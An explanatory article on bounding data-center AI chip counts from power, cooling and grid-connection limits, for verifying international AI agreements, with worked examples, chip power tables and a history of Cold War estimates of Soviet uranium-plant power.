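# Electricity and cooling accounting as an upper bound on data-center compute

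## What a power or cooling limit can show

Electricity and cooling accounting estimates the maximum number of artificial-intelligence chips a data center can run from the site's power and heat. Every running chip draws electricity and releases that energy as heat, so the site's power supply, metered consumption and cooling plant each put an upper limit on the number of chips running there. Researchers have proposed using the method to check international agreements on AI, under which a state or company would declare its chips and the other parties would want to know whether it has more.

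An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations AI systems use, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the best-known kinds. A server is a computer that sits in a rack with others and does work for users elsewhere. An AI server often holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. A data center is a building or group of buildings full of servers, with the electrical and cooling equipment they need.

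### From the grid to the outside air

A watt is a rate of energy flow, one joule per second. Power for a chip arrives at the site on a high-voltage line, and a transformer in the substation lowers the voltage. Cables and switchgear carry the power into the building, usually through an uninterruptible power supply, which uses batteries and electronics to bridge short outages. Distribution units bring it to the rack at a few hundred volts. The server's own power supply converts alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside the chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Each stage loses some energy as heat, so for every watt the site draws for the chip, less than a watt reaches it.

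Nearly all the electricity a chip uses to switch transistors becomes heat in the chip, and the results sent over the network carry away a negligible amount of energy. Moving air, or liquid running through a metal plate on top of the chip, removes the heat, which in most large sites passes into a water circuit. Chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers then release it outdoors. The pumps, fans and compressors that move the heat also use electricity, which becomes heat too. Over a day or so, the heat leaving a data center equals the electricity entering it, apart from small amounts in storage, so an inspector can in principle measure either one.

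IT power is what a data center's computing equipment draws: accelerators, other server parts, network and storage. Facility power is everything the site draws, including IT power, cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period, commonly a year. At a PUE of 1.2, a site takes in 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. Peak PUE, as used here, is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It is usually higher than the yearly PUE because the cooling plant must have enough capacity for the hottest day.

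A power or cooling limit depends on drawing a boundary around the site and counting all the electricity, fuel and heat that cross it. If a gas turbine inside the boundary feeds servers directly, the utility's meter does not record that power.

### The basic inequality

The central claim is one line of arithmetic:

*N* ≤ *P* / *p*

*N* is the number of accelerators running at once, *P* is the power available to run them, and *p* is the minimum power one accelerator needs for the work in question, including its share of the server's power. If the known limit is on facility power *F*, some of that power goes to cooling and losses, so the inequality becomes *N* ≤ *F* / (PUE × *p*).

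In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site with a facility limit of 156 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2 has 130 megawatts for computing, enough by that estimate to run 100,000 H100s.

That number is a reasonable guess at what an ordinary operator would install, but it is not yet an upper bound. The 1.3 kilowatts come from Nvidia's data sheet for a complete server, and an operator can set a power cap that holds each chip below its rated power but makes it somewhat slower. If each chip and its share of the server could do useful work on 1 kilowatt, the same 130 megawatts would power 130,000 chips. A lower PUE would also raise the count. If the site's PUE is actually 1.1, it could power about 109,000 chips even at 1.3 kilowatts each.

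An upper bound must set every uncertain quantity to the credible value that allows the most accelerators: the highest supply, the lowest PUE and the lowest power per accelerator. The result will nearly always exceed the true number, often by a good deal, whereas a best estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. The slack is the difference between the number of accelerators the bound allows and the number actually running, and an operator who wanted to run undeclared accelerators would have to fit them within it.

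### Capacity and consumption

*P* can come from two kinds of evidence. A capacity bound uses equipment limits, such as a transformer's rating or the most heat per hour that a row of cooling towers can release. A consumption bound uses measured electricity or heat.

Suppose the site with 130 megawatts of capacity for computing never uses more than 91 megawatts of it. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the capacity bound is 100,000 accelerators and the consumption bound is 70,000. The 39-megawatt difference between rating and use is the headroom. If 60,000 chips are actually running, the slack is 40,000 chips under the capacity bound and 10,000 under the consumption bound. The consumption bound is tighter but harder to obtain. An outsider can sometimes infer a transformer's rating from photographs or planning documents, while a consumption figure requires a meter that the verifier trusts or someone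 else's records.

A capacity bound holds until somebody installs more equipment, even through months when nobody is monitoring the data center, whereas a consumption bound covers only the period measured. The meter's reading interval also limits how much detail a consumption bound gives. A monthly total yields only an average, so it is the same whether 70,000 chips run all month or 140,000 run for half the month and are off for the rest.

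### Chips present, chips running, and operations

The inequality limits the number of chips that can run at once, which is different from the number of chips on the site or the number of calculations they perform over a period.

Chips that are switched off draw no power, so a warehouse beside the data center could hold another 100,000 accelerators without affecting the electricity supply or the cooling towers. The operator could later truck them to a place with spare power. An operator could also keep twice as many chips as the site can power and run them in shifts. This may not matter much for an agreement that restricts the use of chips, since idle chips train no models. If an agreement restricts ownership, a power limit is not enough, because only a physical count or supply-chain records can show how many chips the operator owns.

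Operations are harder to infer than running chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the problem in detail and find no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, even with good measurements. Its utilization, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. In principle the total follows from multiplying power by efficiency at every moment and adding up:

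operations from time *a* to time *b* = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the power of the chips in watts and *e* is the number of operations they perform per joule. The difficulty is that *e* varies with the type of arithmetic, how much data the chip must fetch from memory, its temperature and its clock speed. Operations rise in proportion to clock speed, but power rises faster, so a chip running below full speed can perform more operations per joule. Some of the operations may also be repeats, because training programs often recompute a result to save the memory needed to store it.

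A verifier can still set an upper bound on operations by assuming that the hardware ran at its best possible efficiency for the whole period. Because utilization varies so widely, that bound can be far above the number of operations the chips performed. Counting chip-hours, the number of running chips multiplied by the hours they run, requires less evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on the distribution units that feed the servers, together with cameras and seals against tampering. Measuring the whole site takes only a few standard meters, but the verifier must then subtract the electricity used by ordinary processors, network switches and cooling, and each subtraction adds error.

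### Why a verifier wants an upper bound

Other verification methods count individual chips. Scher and Thiergart, for example, describe chips that would answer signals from servers at known locations. Each chip would sign its answer with a secret key, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. If 10,000 chips answer from a site, the verifier knows that at least 10,000 are there, but can't set a maximum because unregistered chips won't answer. Reading serial numbers also gives only a minimum if the operator chooses which racks the inspector sees.

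A power limit covers all the chips at a site together, declared or not, because each needs electricity. It cannot identify individual chips or tell a declared accelerator from an undeclared one. But if the declared chips account for nearly all the power a site can supply, little is left to run others. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. They divide the second task between known data centers and hidden ones. A power limit is most directly useful at a known site, where the verifier has something definite to measure.

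### The Urals power estimates

Intelligence analysts applied this reasoning to factories long before anyone applied it to computers. In the 1950s the United States wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing for weapons. Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps drive uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. The pumping takes enormous amounts of electricity, and for a plant of known design, output is proportional to power.

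In 1957, American officials expected aerial photographs to give information "on electric power consumption, cooling water consumption, plant arrangement and size", according to a briefing quoted in *Mission to Birch Woods* by Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who chose nuclear targets for the U-2 spy plane. In August 1957, a U-2 photographed a large atomic site near Tomsk in Siberia. The pictures showed a power station with an estimated capacity of 400 megawatts, still being expanded, and four working diffusion buildings with a fifth under construction. Lowenhaupt put the diffusion plant at about a sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which drew about 2,000 megawatts. The station's capacity did not cap the site's power use, because the site also received power from a second station in Tomsk and from the regional grid. The photographs also didn't show how long each installation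 had been working, which the analysts needed to know to estimate production. A defector who had served there in a construction brigade supplied much of that timetable the following spring.

The fullest account of the method is Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a once-secret article that the CIA released in 1994. It describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, a former Boston Edison engineer, worked out the power supply of three atomic sites in the Urals when the Soviet Union treated all facts about electric power as secret. Reeves identified which lines and generators fed a site and how many megawatts they could be delivering. CIA economists instead estimated all the electricity generated in the region and subtracted ordinary consumption. Managers doubted that either method, or the two combined, would give reliable figures.

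In August 1958 Reeves came across a photograph of the control room in Sverdlovsk that directed the Urals grid, printed in the magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the wall showed power stations, substations and lines, with the names taped over. He recognized one station, a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed the layout of its connections. From there he followed lines whose construction the Soviet press had reported. He interpreted certain dots on the board as generators. His counts for two other stations, five and eight, matched what a British delegation had seen in 1957.

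Reeves needed other evidence for the parts of the picture that the magazine had cropped. A Soviet anniversary book said that a missing power line ran 102 miles from a station in the north, supposedly to Sverdlovsk. He measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. Photographs from a camera balloon recovered off Iceland later confirmed that the line bypassed the one large industrial town on its way. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs.

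In April 1959 an analyst estimated the power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, for the Verkh Neyvinsk plant and 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym. In July a U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and detailed study of the pictures indicated that his figure for the plant was about 10 percent too high. This check relied on interpreting photographs rather than reading a meter, but it came from a separate source and the result fell within his margin of error.

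Reeves wanted a best estimate. For an upper bound, the right number would have been the top of his range, 1,150 megawatts, which was about a quarter higher than the figure derived from the photographs.

Analysts were much less successful at converting megawatts into estimates of uranium output. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants, but was still very uncertain about their efficiency and therefore their output. It also missed the Soviet move from diffusion to centrifuges, which use perhaps a twentieth of the electricity or less. In a 1964 national estimate, analysts judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because of the size of the diffusion complex. According to Bukharin, a full industrial centrifuge plant was by then running at Novouralsk,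 the closed city that the CIA knew as Verkh Neyvinsk. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, dates the start of the changeover to 1964 and its completion to the early 1990s.

An AI chip's performance per watt, the equivalent of plant efficiency, is easier to learn, at least for models on open sale, because a verifier can buy one and measure it. The centrifuge error could still recur with a chip the verifier has never seen. Scher and Thiergart cite growth in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same megawatts would support roughly four times as much computing after three years. A verifier who assumed a data center was using last year's chips when it had newer ones would set the ceiling on computing too low.

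In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, wrote to the security chief, Lavrenti Beria, about the site for the first plutonium complex. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes, he warned that water in cooling towers would reach about 80 degrees Celsius and that the steam would reveal the plant, especially in winter. He added that a plant beside a lake could do without towers. The complex was built beside Lake Kyzyltash.

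### Energy monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

The first detailed lists of ways to verify an AI agreement, published in 2024, included electricity monitoring. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten methods and class it as one that a state can use without the other side's consent. The state could monitor passively, by obtaining grid data through espionage, or actively, with devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected the growth was exaggerated.

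Wasil and colleagues propose converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations and using that to judge whether the site exceeds its permitted size. They concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The difficulties that Baker and colleagues describe suggest stopping the conversion a step earlier, at the number of chips running, because the verifier can estimate that without knowing how well the software uses the chips. Wasil and colleagues' list of ways to evade detection includes putting a data center inside a power plant and pumping its heat into a large body of water, much as Kurchatov had proposed for plutonium.

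Scher and Thiergart distinguish two uses of electricity data. Power grid analysis is used to find undeclared data centers from a country's grid and off-grid generation. Power accounting compares the measured draw of a known site with what its declared chips should need. They warn that this comparison becomes difficult where old and new chips, or AI and other computing, share a site. They generally prefer to track the chips themselves from the factory onward, partly because small clusters draw too little power to stand out.

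Later texts also treat power consumption as a way to find hidden data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares the power use of a data center containing hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city and notes that satellites can see its supply lines. Aluminum smelters have similar power supplies, so the draft considers inspecting all of them in case one has been secretly converted into a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include monitoring power consumption, which the paper classes as a way to find hidden facilities.

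Recent work also examines whether power measurements can show what the chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a passive meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm, and that hiding it is expensive.

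## From megawatts to a number of accelerators

The number of accelerators a site can run depends on the power each one needs. A chip's data sheet gives only part of that figure, because the server, network, storage and cooling also draw power. The usual method multiplies the chip's rated power by a factor for each of these.

### The conversion formula

*N* = *F* / (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE)

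*F* is again the site's facility power, and *N* is the number of accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps the research organization uses to estimate the number of chips in large data centers when nobody has published a count.

Thermal design power, or TDP, is the maker's rated maximum sustained power for one accelerator. For the Nvidia H100 it is 700 watts.

Server overhead is the rated power of a whole server divided by the rated power of the accelerators in it. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. The eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, which gives the factor of 1.82 in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

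IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. By coincidence, 1.14 was also the average PUE of specialized AI data centers in the United States in 2023, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

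Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Google's yearly PUE averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

For an H100 at a large cloud company's site, the formula gives

700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 1.74 kW

of facility power per chip. The 156-megawatt site from the previous section could then run about 89,500 H100s. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip gave 100,000, because it covers the server but leaves out the separate switches and storage. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the number falls to about 77,000.

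Makers other than Nvidia publish less about their servers. For their chips, Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 1.74 to cover server and IT overhead together, a factor it takes from the GB200 rack. For a rough total of all the world's AI chips, it multiplies TDP by 2.5 to get facility power directly. For the H100, this gives almost the same answer, 1.75 kilowatts.

Meta's planning figures are a check on the formula. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta fitted chips into a data center with 150 megawatts of IT power. The formula gives 103,000 H100s, and Meta's planners calculated 108,000. For the newer GB200 at its full 1,200 watts, the formula gives 72,000 and the planners calculated 74,000. But Meta chose to run its GB200s at 960 watts, which left room in its plan for 86,000, about 20 percent more than the formula's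 72,000.

### Power figures for current chips

Power ratings per GPU have generally risen with each generation. The H100 and H200 are rated at 700 watts, the B200 at 1,000, the B300 at 1,100 and the GB200, a module that combines GPUs with a CPU, at up to 1,200 per GPU. The table also lists each chip's share of its server's or rack's power and compares its performance per watt with the H100's.

| Accelerator | Rated power, chip alone | Power with share of server or rack | Performance per watt (H100 = 1) |
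|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.28 kW | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200, full power | 1,200 W | 1.74 kW | 1.7 (Meta's projection) |
| Nvidia GB200, Meta's setting | 960 W (cap) | 1.37 kW | 1.9 (Meta's projection) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.8 or 2.3 kW (press reports) | 1.89 kW | about 6 (estimate) |
| Google TPU v5p | – | 0.54 kW (measured average) | about 0.8 (estimate) |
| Google TPU v6e | – | 0.27 kW (measured average) | about 3.3 (estimate) |
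| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | about 1.6 kW (estimate) | about 0.4 (estimate) |

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, shows how uncertain a new chip's power can be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put the rating at 2.3 kilowatts per chip, up from 1.8. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide*, written by a vendor, says Nvidia has published no such rating, and traces the widely repeated figures of 190 and 230 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack to a single analyst. Those figures would mean 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia gives 136 kilowatts as the power operators would conventionally reserve for a 72-chip Rubin rack, or 1.89 kilowatts per chip with everything else in the rack included. That is less than the 2.3 kilowatts reported for the chip alone, so either Nvidia's racks ran at a reduced setting or the press figure is wrong. The performance estimate in the table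 uses Nvidia's rated speed, which may need more than 1.89 kilowatts per chip.

The TPU figures come from *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which reports average power measured across Google's working machines. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its average power somewhat overstates the TPUs' efficiency, because the average includes hours of light use. The Ascend figures are derived from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects the power and computing performance of a building meant for 100,000 of these chips. Amazon's Trainium has no row because Amazon gives no wattage for it.

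### Rated and measured draw

A server's rating is the power to provide in case all its components peak at once, which rarely happens in normal operation. Meta's engineers added up the maximum power of every component in a rack of 36 GB200s and got 72 kilowatts, but they reserved only 49 kilowatts for the rack.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares the rated power of servers with eight H100s each to the power they drew in nine training runs. The data combine measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud company. The highest average draw in any run was 7.79 kilowatts, 76 percent of the rated 10.2. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 servers drew an average of 7.67 kilowatts per server. The lowest average was 4.6 kilowatts, in an image-recognition run that kept the chips busy only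 about a third of the time. The highest single reading was 8.76 kilowatts, still well below the rating.

At 7.79 kilowatts per server, each H100 and its share of the server use 0.97 kilowatts instead of 1.28. Facility power per chip falls from 1.74 to 1.33 kilowatts, so the 156-megawatt site can run about 117,000 chips. A verifier who relied on the data sheet would calculate a capacity of 89,500 chips, which is too low by more than 27,000.

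Measurements of the chips alone vary more widely. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran the same programs on B200s and B300s. A large image model built as a transformer, the design also used in chatbots, drew about 95 percent or more of the rated power on both chips. An older type of image model drew only 36 percent on the B300. The researchers logged one of the eight chips in a server and assumed the others behaved alike, but that assumption is unlikely to explain differences this large.

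The reported explanation for the low draw is that the programs issue many small operations and the chip waits between them. The waiting also slows the programs. On the model that drew 36 percent, the B300 was 5.6 times slower than the B200. An operator running such programs could therefore fit many more chips into a power budget, but would get little computing from them. A large transformer keeps the chips busy with big matrix multiplications, so its draw per chip is usually high unless the operator limits it.

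A chip's power draw also depends on the data it processes. In tests of the H100 and H200, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues found that a chip could draw up to 100 watts more when multiplying random numbers than constant ones, because random numbers make more transistors switch (*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, 2026).

Google measured an average draw of 2,173 watts for a machine with eight TPU v6e chips, which take 153 watts each, so the whole machine uses 1.78 times as much power as its accelerators. Across the five TPU types that Schneider and colleagues studied, this ratio runs from about 1.6 to 2.2. The 1.74 factor that Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's rack implies a server overhead of only about 1.5. A best estimate for a Google site should probably use a higher factor, but the lower one is safer for an upper bound.

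Chips that are idle but switched on also use some of the power. An idle H100 server draws 1.8 kilowatts, about a quarter of what it uses in heavy training. Schneider and colleagues put idle power for Google's machines at about 60 percent of the average. An operator who wants to hide extra chips within a power limit has to shut them down completely when not in use.

### What a power cap costs

An operator can reduce a chip's draw below the lowest level measured in ordinary work by setting a power cap. The chip then slows its clock, which lowers power by a larger proportion than speed. This is because switching power is proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock needs less voltage.

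Ujeniya and colleagues capped 16 H100s and 16 H200s at levels from 200 to 700 watts and ran each test 50 times per chip. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts made large matrix multiplications much faster, but between 500 and 700 watts, each additional 100 watts increased speed by only about 10 percent. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts therefore reduces the chip's power by 29 percent and its speed by about 17 percent.

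A power cap slows a chip less when the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory. The H100 kept its full memory speed even at a cap of 200 watts. The H200, whose memory is about twice as fast, slowed down at caps of 300 watts and below. It also drew about 250 watts when capped at 200, so a verifier can't take a cap as proof of how much power a chip uses.

Below a certain power cap, performance drops steeply. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested server cards rated at 600 watts. With a language model answering one request at a time, it found that the cards ran at the same speed at every cap from 400 to 600 watts but were 3.1 times slower at 300 watts. But when four requests arrived per second, the 300-watt cap used the least energy per word of output. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), which compared the H100, the H200 and AMD's MI300X, likewise found that no single power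 limit is best for all chips and tasks.

Whether capping increases the total amount of computing depends on the equipment around the chip. If *p* is the cap, *f*(*p*) the speed of one chip at that cap and *c* the power of everything else per chip, a site with IT power *P* has a total speed of

*T*(*p*) = *P* · *f*(*p*) / (*p* + *c*)

Lowering *p* lets the site run more chips but slows each of them, and *c* stays the same. Capping an H100 at 500 watts instead of 700 makes it 17 percent slower. If the rest of the server uses its rated share of 575 watts per chip, the site can power 19 percent more chips, but total computing falls by about 2 percent. If the rest of the server needs only 225 watts per chip, the site can power 28 percent more chips, and total computing rises by about 5 percent.

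Meta solved a more detailed version of this equation for the GB200 before the chips arrived, using simulated training runs. Cutting the power cap per chip from 1,200 to 1,000 watts made each chip 5 percent slower but raised the cluster's total speed by 9 percent, which implies about 15 percent more chips. At 900 watts, each chip was 12 percent slower than at 1,200 and the total gain shrank to 6 percent, with about 20 percent more chips. The planners chose 960 watts. After measuring the installed racks, they raised the cap to 1,020 watts, which made the expected workloads 2 to 3 percent faster. The data center ended up with about 83,000 GB200s, slightly fewer than planned, because of other constraints such as the size of the network switches.

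In these figures, the number of chips keeps rising as the cap falls, while total computing peaks at a cap of around 1,000 watts. An operator who wants the most computing from a site has no reason to set the cap far below that. But a verifier who needs to bound the number of chips running can't rule out lower caps, because only the cost of buying so many slow chips discourages them.

A best estimate uses the typical draw, but an upper bound needs the lowest draw at which the chip is still worth running. For H100s at the 156-megawatt site, a plausible choice is a cap of 500 watts. The rest of the server might add 225 watts per chip, an eighth of what the whole server draws when idle, which is deliberately low. The yearly PUE of 1.09 should replace the peak value of 1.2, because on most days the site doesn't need the power it reserves for cooling in the hottest weather. With an IT overhead of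 1.14, each chip then needs 0.90 kilowatts of facility power:

| Assumption | Facility power per H100 | H100s on 156 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 1.74 kW | 89,500 |
| Highest measured training average | 1.33 kW | 117,000 |
| 500-watt cap, low overheads | 0.90 kW | 173,000 |

The last figure is almost twice the first. If the operator had declared 89,500 H100s and secretly capped all of them at 500 watts, the site could power more than 80,000 others, but each declared chip would lose about a sixth of its performance on heavy computation. The bound also depends on the verifier's judgment that nobody would run an H100 much below 500 watts, which could be wrong for work limited by memory.

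### Dynamic power allocation

Nvidia now markets software for running more chips on the same power, as part of a package called DSX MaxLPS. Operators have traditionally reserved the maximum power each rack might draw, so whatever a rack doesn't use is wasted. The software, still a developer preview, continuously measures the power drawn by chips and racks. When one rack uses less than its share, the software raises the limits of others while keeping the group's total within its budget.

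Nvidia reports that the full package cuts the power an operator must reserve from 125 to 90 kilowatts for a GB200 rack and from 136 to 101 kilowatts for a Rubin rack. The same supply then supports 39 percent more GB200 racks or 35 percent more Rubin racks. Nvidia says the racks kept their output, but it is describing its own product and tested it only on inference, which is running finished models for users. Training draws more power on average, so it leaves less unused power for extra racks.

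Nvidia advises operators to build the space, cooling, network and power distribution for the full number of racks at the start, even if they leave some positions empty, and then add racks as the work shifts from training to inference. An operator who does this can increase the number of chips by a third or more without construction visible by satellite. A capacity bound based on the old reserve of 125 kilowatts per rack would be too low as soon as the operator turned the software on.

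For a site with 100 megawatts of facility power, Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin chips with this package, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At 101 kilowatts per rack, those chips draw about 56 megawatts. In Nvidia's sample budget for such a site, 20 megawatts go to cooling and other facility needs, 10 are lost in the racks, and 10 are unavailable because of failures, restarts and pauses to save work. A determined operator might recover some of this power. If the overheads were those in the conversion formula, 73 megawatts would reach the racks, enough for about 52,000 chips.

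### The same power, different amounts of computing

A verifier can infer little about computing power from a count of chips without also knowing their type. To add up different chips, analysts use a unit called the H100-equivalent, which is the performance of one H100. Epoch AI defines this unit by the H100's peak rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

Compute per megawatt of IT power can differ widely between large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 megawatts for a site in Nebraska, or about 840 per megawatt. A site full of H100s at rated power would have about 690 per megawatt.

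The power and chip figures for both sites are estimates. For Omaha, Epoch AI estimated power largely from the cooling towers and inferred the mix of TPUs from what Google had available at the time. For Horinger, it assumed Ascend 910B and 910C chips and scaled its figures down because only about 76 percent of the rack space in the area is reportedly occupied. An upper bound would have to omit that reduction.

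The differences within Omaha are larger than those between the two sites. Each of its buildings has 79 megawatts of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, added 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third added 111,000 in 2026. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building will add about 400,000 in 2028, ten times as much as the first with the same IT power.

To set an upper bound on computing, a verifier must therefore assume the most efficient chips the operator could have obtained. At Horinger, a peak PUE of 1.2 would put facility power at 204 megawatts. If a site of that size were filled with Rubin chips at the density in Nvidia's specification, it would have about 720,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the estimate. Export controls make this unlikely in China, but a verifier who rules it out for that reason is using evidence other than power.

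Estimates of how fast efficiency improves depend on the type of arithmetic. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that performance per watt in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI uses a slower rate, a factor of 1.26 a year, to project future systems. Google's measurements of energy use show a similar pace. Energy per operation fell by two-thirds between the TPU v4i of 2020 and the v6e of 2024, which is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

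The faster rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a factor of 1.6 a year, fits the latest chips only for low-precision arithmetic. By its specification, Nvidia's Rubin performs about 6.2 times as many eight-bit operations per megawatt of facility power as the H100, but only 2.8 times as many sixteen-bit ones. Over the roughly four years between the two chips, those ratios work out to factors of about 1.6 and 1.3 a year. AI companies have moved much of their training to eight-bit numbers, so the faster rate may be the relevant one for a limit on training.

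Gains on a particular task can be larger still. Nvidia advertises ten times as much text output per megawatt for Rubin as for the previous generation, based on the cloud company CoreWeave's test of one model. The performance-per-watt figures in the table of chips suggest a gain of a little over three times.

If an agreement limited a site to 100 megawatts, the operator could run about 57,000 H100s at rated power. Replacing them with 40,000 Rubin chips would give the operator the equivalent of about 354,000 H100s. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, the computing that a fixed power limit allows multiplies by 2.4 in three years and by 4.3 in five. To hold computing steady, the parties would have to lower the limit by about a quarter each year, or by more than a third if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.6.

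## Grid connections and substation ratings

If a site buys all its electricity, its grid connection sets the first limit on *F*, the facility power in the conversion formula. Power passes through several kinds of equipment between the transmission line and the building, and the site can draw no more than the equipment with the lowest capacity can carry. The site's contract with the utility usually sets a maximum below that.

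### From the transmission line to the building

A large data center usually takes power at a transmission voltage such as 138 or 345 kilovolts, and the substation's transformers often lower this to between 13 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear, a row of metal cabinets containing circuit breakers, then divides the supply among feeders, the cables that run to the buildings.

Lines, breakers and cables have ratings in amperes because current heats them. In the three-phase alternating current that grids use, a current *I* at voltage *V* carries an apparent power of

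*S* = √3 · *V* · *I*

Engineers measure the apparent power of large equipment in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A 138-kilovolt line rated at 1,000 amperes can carry 239 MVA. The real power in megawatts is the same or slightly lower, as explained with the transformer ratings below.

A verifier finds the limit for a whole site by adding up the ratings of the equipment that runs in parallel at each stage and taking the smallest total. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical but typical connection to the 156-megawatt site from the earlier sections.

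| Stage | Equipment | Total rating | Total with one unit out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | 2 lines, 138 kV, 1,000 A each | 478 MVA | 239 MVA |
| Transformers | 3 units, 100 MVA each | 300 MVA | 200 MVA |
| Main breakers | 3 breakers, 34.5 kV, 2,000 A each | 359 MVA | 239 MVA |
| Feeders | 12 cables, 34.5 kV, 600 A each | 430 MVA | 394 MVA |

The site's engineers would use the last column for planning, so that the data center keeps running when any one unit fails. An upper bound has to come from the column before it, where the transformers set the limit at 300 MVA, almost twice what the site needs.

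### Contractual and physical limits

The interconnection agreement between a data center and its utility sets the maximum power the site may draw. Before agreeing to a limit, grid engineers simulate whether the network could still supply that much power after losing a line or a power station. The weak point may be far from the site, so the site's own equipment can be rated for much more power than the agreement allows.

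Drawing more power than the connection agreement allows often has no immediate physical effect. The utility can see the excess on its meter and, depending on the contract, can charge the customer, require a new study or disconnect the site. The contractual limit is therefore only as reliable as the utility that enforces it. If the state under inspection controls the utility, a verifier should rely on the substation equipment's ratings instead.

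Too much current heats an overhead line, making it expand and sag toward the ground. An overloaded transformer wears out faster, and its temperature sensors eventually set off an alarm or disconnect it. Breakers respond sooner, opening when a relay measures current above a set value for too long. An engineer can change that value in minutes, so it limits an operator less than the thickness of the conductors does.

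An agreement can also cap the power a site takes from the grid without capping the power it uses. The *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, records the state regulator's approval of rules for a "Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network". In Texas, a private use network is a site whose own generators supply some of its load, so it can use more power than its grid limit.

### Reading a transformer's nameplate

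A transformer's rating is in MVA because its heating depends on voltage and current, whether or not they rise and fall together. When they are slightly out of step, some of the power flows back and forth without doing any work. The power factor is the share that does work:

real power (MW) = apparent power (MVA) × power factor

Data centers typically run at 0.95 or higher, since the power supplies in modern servers include circuits that correct the timing.

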